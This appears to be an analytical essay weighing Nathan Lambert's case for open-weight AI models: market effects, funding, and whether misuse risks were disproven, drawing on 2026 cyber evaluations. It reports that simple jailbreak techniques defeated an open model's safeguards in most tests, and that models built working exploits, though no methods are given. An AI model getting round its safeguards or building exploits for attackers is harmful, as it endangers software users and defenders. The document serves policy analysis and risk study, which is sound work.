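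Lambert's own position has a similar tension. He welcomes open models because they spread power, yet in the same article he says it is important to him that American companies still make the best models, so that the United States can "control the trajectory of the technology and its values". He can consistently want both because he expects open models to stay somewhat behind closed ones. But someone in Brazil or India might not think this arrangement spreads power very much.

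### Do open models starve the frontier?

Lambert's article was prompted by the mid-July 2026 launch of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. He estimated that Kimi K3 had cut the lead of the best closed American models to perhaps three to five months, from six to nine. Axios reported in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that companies had already been moving from premium American models to cheaper Chinese ones.

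Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, responded on X that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist". He reasons that if customers can get a nearly equivalent model for little more than the cost of running it, closed laboratories have to cut their margins. They would then have less profit to spend on the next model, and investors expecting lower profits would give them less money, so progress at the frontier would slow. The Decoder reports the same reasoning, and Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes Ball's more colourful forecast that a world dominated by open weights could end in "full AI communism". Ball has an interest in the argument because OpenAI's margins are at stake, although Lambert describes him as personally supportive of open models.

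Lambert agreed with Ball that open models take money away from the leading laboratories. "He is right," Lambert wrote in Interconnects, though he thought the effect would be too weak to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the most valuable companies in the world. He disagreed that the effect was bad, because he placed less value on faster progress at the frontier. He argued that cheaper models spread AI through the economy, while slower progress at the frontier gives people more time to deal with new capabilities and lets more of them influence the outcome. He also thought that any one company would very likely have trouble controlling such a technology safely.

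A blog post called *Open-source communism* rejects the premise they share. Its author compares model weights to programming languages, which Google and Microsoft give away and still raise money easily, because the value lies in the tools and products around them. As models become more alike, the author expects American laboratories to win on developer tools and integrations, just as PC users switch to a new MacBook for Apple's ecosystem and not for the extra speed. The comparison is strained, because the laboratories sell access to their models, while Google never had to recover the cost of a programming language that way. If the author is right anyway, Ball has no need to worry, but Lambert has a new problem, because the leading companies would keep their customers and much of their power however good the free models became.

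A shortage of computing power also limits this mechanism. Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after launching K3 because it could not meet demand. Releasing the weights lets other companies meet the remaining demand, but they need chips too. By November, Lambert was writing that start-ups hosting open models were struggling to get enough chips because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much capacity. As a result, there was little price competition between hosts, and he thought the closed laboratories would win on economies of scale if hosts kept charging large margins. While a few companies hold the machines needed to run open models, those models do less damage to frontier revenue than Ball fears and reduce the concentration of power less than Lambert hopes.

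### Who pays for fully open models

Making models takes even more money than running them, and a nonprofit that gives everything away has to get that money from others. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, awarded Ai2 $152 million to build open models for science, about half from each. Fully open American models thus depend considerably on the government and one of the industry's largest companies.

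Nvidia also has a reason to make models cheap, since they complement its chips. Lambert explains that it does not want a few giant customers to dominate AI, because they could design their own chips and cut into its profits. Having many model builders would give Nvidia many buyers. Unusually for a large company, it therefore shares Lambert's interest in spreading power over models, but it has no comparable reason to spread power over chips.

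In November 2026, Nvidia announced that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned with immediate effect. On 14 November, Lambert called this a major setback for American open models. Nvidia's financial reasons for supporting them had not changed, but he regarded the support as one of Huang's personal bets and thought the money would "very likely dry up". He also expected to miss Huang's political protection when some politicians wanted to restrict open models. The alarm may have been premature. A chapter of Lambert's *Podcast #21* (2026), dated 2 December, was titled "Jensen's blip", which suggests something temporary. Even so, Lambert had feared for a whole field because one person left one company, which is at odds with the movement's aim of reducing the concentration of power.

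Lambert left Ai2 despite its award. In his Interconnects farewell post of June 2026, he writes that changes were clearly coming after Olmo 3 and that he never got another big post-training project off the ground. He mentions a "rebuild" at the institute but doesn't explain it. He also says he came very close to taking an industry job in the preceding weeks, and he blames a system in which scientists struggle to find support for work in the public interest. In the essay, he had urged experienced researchers to make the opposite move, from big technology companies to places like Ai2.

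Lambert stayed in open research but moved to a new organisation. His *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026) introduces Trillium Labs, his nonprofit for post-training, where he is executive director. According to the disclosures on the Interconnects website, he has also been a paid adviser since June to Arcee AI, which builds open-weight models, and to Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies. He now has a commercial as well as a professional interest in open models doing well, though these ties don't discredit his arguments.

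Trillium faces a harder version of the problem Lambert conceded in 2024. His *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), the slides for a talk at Cornell that November, begins with the warning that complete, frontier-level post-training is "rapidly becoming less accessible" because of the resources it takes. He compares it to pretraining at the start of 2023. Post-training was the part of the process where a small team could still compete using someone else's base model, as his own had with Tülu 3. He thinks the problem is solvable with a lot of funding and commitment.

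Marin, another nonprofit-funded project, gives an idea of what a smaller budget can do. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes its Snowball model, released in October 2026 with everything needed to reproduce it. The project estimates that Snowball performs about as well as gpt-oss and is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Feuer says that open tools for reinforcement learning are immature and that good public data for it is scarce. Many commercial start-ups address these problems by buying private datasets and hiring large engineering teams, but Marin chose not to do either.

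Snowball was nevertheless cheap for its performance. Before post-training, it beat Marin's earlier 32-billion-parameter model on the tests used to launch that model, with a tenth of the computation. A well-run nonprofit can therefore make a model that would have been among the best open ones a year or so earlier, and the cost of doing so is falling. But it gets no closer to deciding what frontier models look like unless its costs fall faster than the leading companies' budgets grow.

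## Had the feared risks of open models been disproved?

The benefits Lambert describes would count for less if powerful open models also did serious harm. He addresses that possibility in one sentence of the Interconnects essay, writing that many of the risks "experts" (his quotation marks) expected open-source models to spread, "from disinformation, biosecurity risks, phishing scams, and more have been disproven".

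His only citation appears to be *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a February 2024 position paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. Several of its 25 authors worked for organisations that release or promote open models, including Meta, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Mozilla, so the group had little reason to exaggerate the dangers. But they found that hardly anyone had measured the dangers properly, which does not disprove them.

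### Six steps, applied to phishing

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk, or what an open model adds to existing dangers. They use these steps to grade one published study for each of seven kinds of misuse. For phishing, they chose Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing, the practice of tailoring a scam email to a particular victim.

| Step | What an analyst has to establish | What Hazell's study offers |
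|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources | A clear answer: low-skilled scammers have a language model write personalised emails |
| 2. Existing risk | How much harm happens without open models | Examples of successful scams, but no estimate of the overall harm |
| 3. Existing defences | How well current protections work | Little on how often email services and operating systems stop such messages |
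| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add | Nothing on whether they help a scammer get past those protections |
| 5. New defences | How easily people could adapt | Some AI-based defences, but no analysis of whether anyone needs them |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions the conclusion depends on | No examination of them, such as whether writing emails was already cheap |

The fourth step matters most. Even if a model can write a convincing email in seconds, the scammer still has to get it past a spam filter, which can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. The victim still has to hand over a password or some money. The model adds little if writing was never the hard part, but it could add a lot if the effort of writing had limited these scams to a few rich targets. Hazell's study cannot show which is true.

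### What the cited paper found

The other six studies covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, disinformation, voice-cloning scams, sexual images made without consent, and child sexual abuse material. Six of the seven studies left the analysis incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues stress that this does not make the studies wrong, and conclude that research was "insufficient to effectively characterize the marginal risk". An unmeasured risk could turn out to be large, a possibility Lambert rules out when he writes "disproven".

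Lambert had some evidence on his side. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. On disinformation, they think distributing false content probably costs far more than writing it, because propagandists have to maintain accounts and evade moderators. They also note that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, partly for fear of mass disinformation, and found no evidence of misuse in that time. It was reasonable to suspect from this evidence that experts were overestimating the danger. But all of it concerned the models of the time, and we can infer little about GPT-2's successors from its harmlessness.

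Kapoor and colleagues also applied the test to two risks. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for altered sexual images, because open models had made it easy for non-experts to produce images of specific people, the harm was well documented, and good defences seemed hard to find. Lambert's footnote about the clear risks of image generation is consistent with the second finding.

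The reassuring result on software flaws was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. By 2026 people were arguing about both assumptions.

### The second reader's objection

The reader who objected to "disproven" in a comment under the Interconnects essay wrote that the cited paper shows only that "existing work is insufficient to prove that the risks exist". This summary is fair, and if anything generous to Lambert, given the finding on sexual images.

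The reader added that harms may take years to appear. Good open models had been available for only about a year, and nobody yet knew everything people could do with them. Perhaps Llama 3 405B would be excellent at phone scams with the right further training and a voice model, or perhaps a model would first need to learn to browse the web from a dataset that someone released the next day. The reader thought we would probably find out only when the harm began, or when a red team (testers who play the attacker) tried to cause it and failed. The reader granted that red teams had already tried and failed for some uses, including biosecurity.

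A failed attack is better evidence against the feared risks than an absence of reported attacks. But with open models, that evidence goes out of date, because anyone can keep adding data and tools to a model after its release.

### OLMo next to Llama

The same reader defends OLMo by arguing that it helps researchers far more than bad actors once Llama is public. This is plausible while Llama, the stronger model, is free to download, because a criminal would choose Llama, and knowing what was in OLMo's training data would hardly help with a scam.

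The defence would fail if a fully open model became the best one available for some dangerous task. It would also fail if the data or code were dangerous in themselves. For example, a published recipe for making models good at a harmful skill could help an attacker even if the model released with it was mediocre. The defence also cannot justify the first release of a new capability. And if every developer compares its model only with the last one someone else released, each step will look small even if the steps add up to a large change.

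Ai2's models have stayed far enough behind the frontier for the defence to apply. But Lambert wants open post-training to reach the frontier, and the defence weakens as fully open models get closer to it.

### Hacking tests in 2026

The evidence on cyberattacks has changed considerably since the essay. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, reports tests of two Chinese open-weight models. On 70 short hacking tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

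The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's hacking ability equal to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. Within weeks, CAISI found that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on a test of developing exploits, which are programs or methods that take advantage of software flaws.

The British exercise had no active defenders, so it cannot show how GLM-5.2 would fare against a well-protected company. But AISI did not try to get the most out of the open models, and the models' safeguards barely hindered the tests. The institute sees the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

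Anthropic had used that time for defence. In April 2026 it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish, to a programme for trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The Anthropic researchers then tested GLM-5.3, which Zhipu had released in August, and found that it was also strong at building complete exploits. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu had held back the weights for two weeks while it evaluated the model's safety with security partners. But simple techniques still defeated the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests, while failing against safeguarded Claude models.

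Anthropic sells a rival product, so its comparison deserves some caution. But CAISI, which has no such interest, also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The security firm Irregular had less dramatic results. GLM-5.3 completed three of its 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

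In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users were automating the search for software flaws with open models. The 2026 tests show that a free model without effective safeguards can now do much more than search for flaws, but they do not measure how much extra damage criminals have done with it.

The wave of serious software flaws that came to light in October 2026, which some people called "Black October", is also poor evidence about the marginal risk of open weights. It shows that AI has made such flaws easier to find, but not that open models were responsible. The biggest case involved PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and let attackers take control of unpatched servers. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that several groups found flaws in PHP with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model.

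### Biology and fraud

Lambert's claims were about three risks: biology, phishing and disinformation. AISI's results are about hacking, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from them, so his claims need separate evidence.

Even Zhipu, an open-weight developer, now takes those risks seriously. In November 2026 it and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, in which Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept that openness carries "distinct, irreversible risks". They point out that a closed provider can watermark what its model produces, whereas someone running an open model can remove the watermark. This makes fake news and phishing messages, which criminals can produce in bulk, harder to recognise.

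The mechanism is plausible, but it mainly concerns the first of the six questions about phishing. To establish the marginal risk, someone would still have to show that more messages get past the filters and more people lose money.

Tse and colleagues also give reasons for restraint. The largest open models need so much computing power and expertise that they mainly help attackers who already have resources. Their framework leaves out the danger of humans losing control of AI because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a major review of the science, for the view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. The report thus leaves the question open, as Kapoor and colleagues did two years earlier.

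The most direct warning about biology came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in the company's July 2026 statement, *Our position on open-weights models*. Anthropic worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. Amodei says testing should determine whether models pose this risk. The 2024 studies that found no significant advantage over using the internet don't resolve the question, because he is concerned with much more capable models.

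### The dispute over restricting open weights

In June 2026, Lambert and Xu published *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, an op-ed that several media outlets had turned down. They call open source "safe, secure" and good for growth. They say the security implications of open models near the frontier are "worth monitoring", but argue that transparency mostly makes models safer because more people can find and fix faults.

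This argument comes from open-source software, where anyone can read the code. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, and most of the models in dispute come without their training data. Fixes also spread less reliably. Tse and colleagues note that a closed provider can correct its model for every user at once, while an open model's developer has to hope others adopt the new version.

In the same month, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making cyberattacks faster and more sophisticated. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep such capabilities from people who would misuse them. If Uren is right, restricting American releases would achieve little, and the urgent task is to strengthen defences.

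The argument intensified in July, when Kimi K3 appeared and reports suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Days later, OpenAI still signed a letter with Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and dozens of other companies urging Washington not to restrict open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent company that did not sign.

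The signatories, many of whom had commercial reasons to favour open models, granted that the risks were real and distinct. They argued that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In his reply, Amodei accepted much of what they said about access, competition and customers' control, but he thought the opposite of their claims about safeguards and defenders was at least as likely.

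Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban. It called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since the criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It instead asked for a requirement that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, be tested for safety before release, with exemptions for weaker models such as those from universities.

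That is much less restrictive than a blanket ban, but its effect depends on what happens to a model that fails, which Amodei does not say. A closed developer could add monitoring and try again, but an open developer has fewer options. If models that failed could not be released, the rule could amount to a ban on the most capable open models. Amodei also concedes that testing would have to be global to work, which means China would have to agree.

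The two sides also differ over what to do while the evidence is incomplete. A developer can restrict or withdraw a closed model when harm appears, but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. That is a good reason to demand more evidence before anyone openly releases a dangerous capability for the first time. It does not settle every case, because delay also holds back research and competition, and Kapoor and colleagues say their test cannot weigh benefits against risks.

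### Lambert's later wording

Lambert responded to the alarm over GLM-5.3 in an Interconnects post, *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, which Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) dates to 6 October 2026. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos and that, more than a month after Zhipu released the weights, there was little public evidence that much had changed. He even said the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had been released as an open model in April. He expected a clear rise in attacks, but thought it would accelerate an existing trend.

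The argument about April is weak. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, defenders had spent four months using Mythos to find flaws. An open Mythos would have given attackers the same tool on the first day, so Anthropic's caution may partly explain the quiet month after GLM-5.3. A month is also a short time, and nobody can monitor what people do with a model on their own machines.

The October flaws came to light soon afterwards. On 30 October, exactly two years after the essay, Lambert wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that he largely stood by the post but was "nervous about it". He pointed out that he is not a cybersecurity expert, regretted not defining "fine", and gave more credit to the people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability without exaggerating. He still thought that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. For example, the research group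 Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 in a test to build a web page that could steal files from a Firefox user's computer, but a real attacker would also have to get victims to visit the page.

This is much more careful than the 2024 essay, in which Lambert declared several risks disproved based on one paper that had not disproved them. In October 2026 he discusses one risk, says what evidence would count against him, and admits that some harm is coming. The change is uneven. In the June op-ed, written for a general audience, the answer to whether open source raises more safety concerns is "Not quite". But in 2024 he described truly open AI as "controllable", among other things, and in the Harvard lecture of October 2026 he asked students, "Are open technology platforms controllable?"
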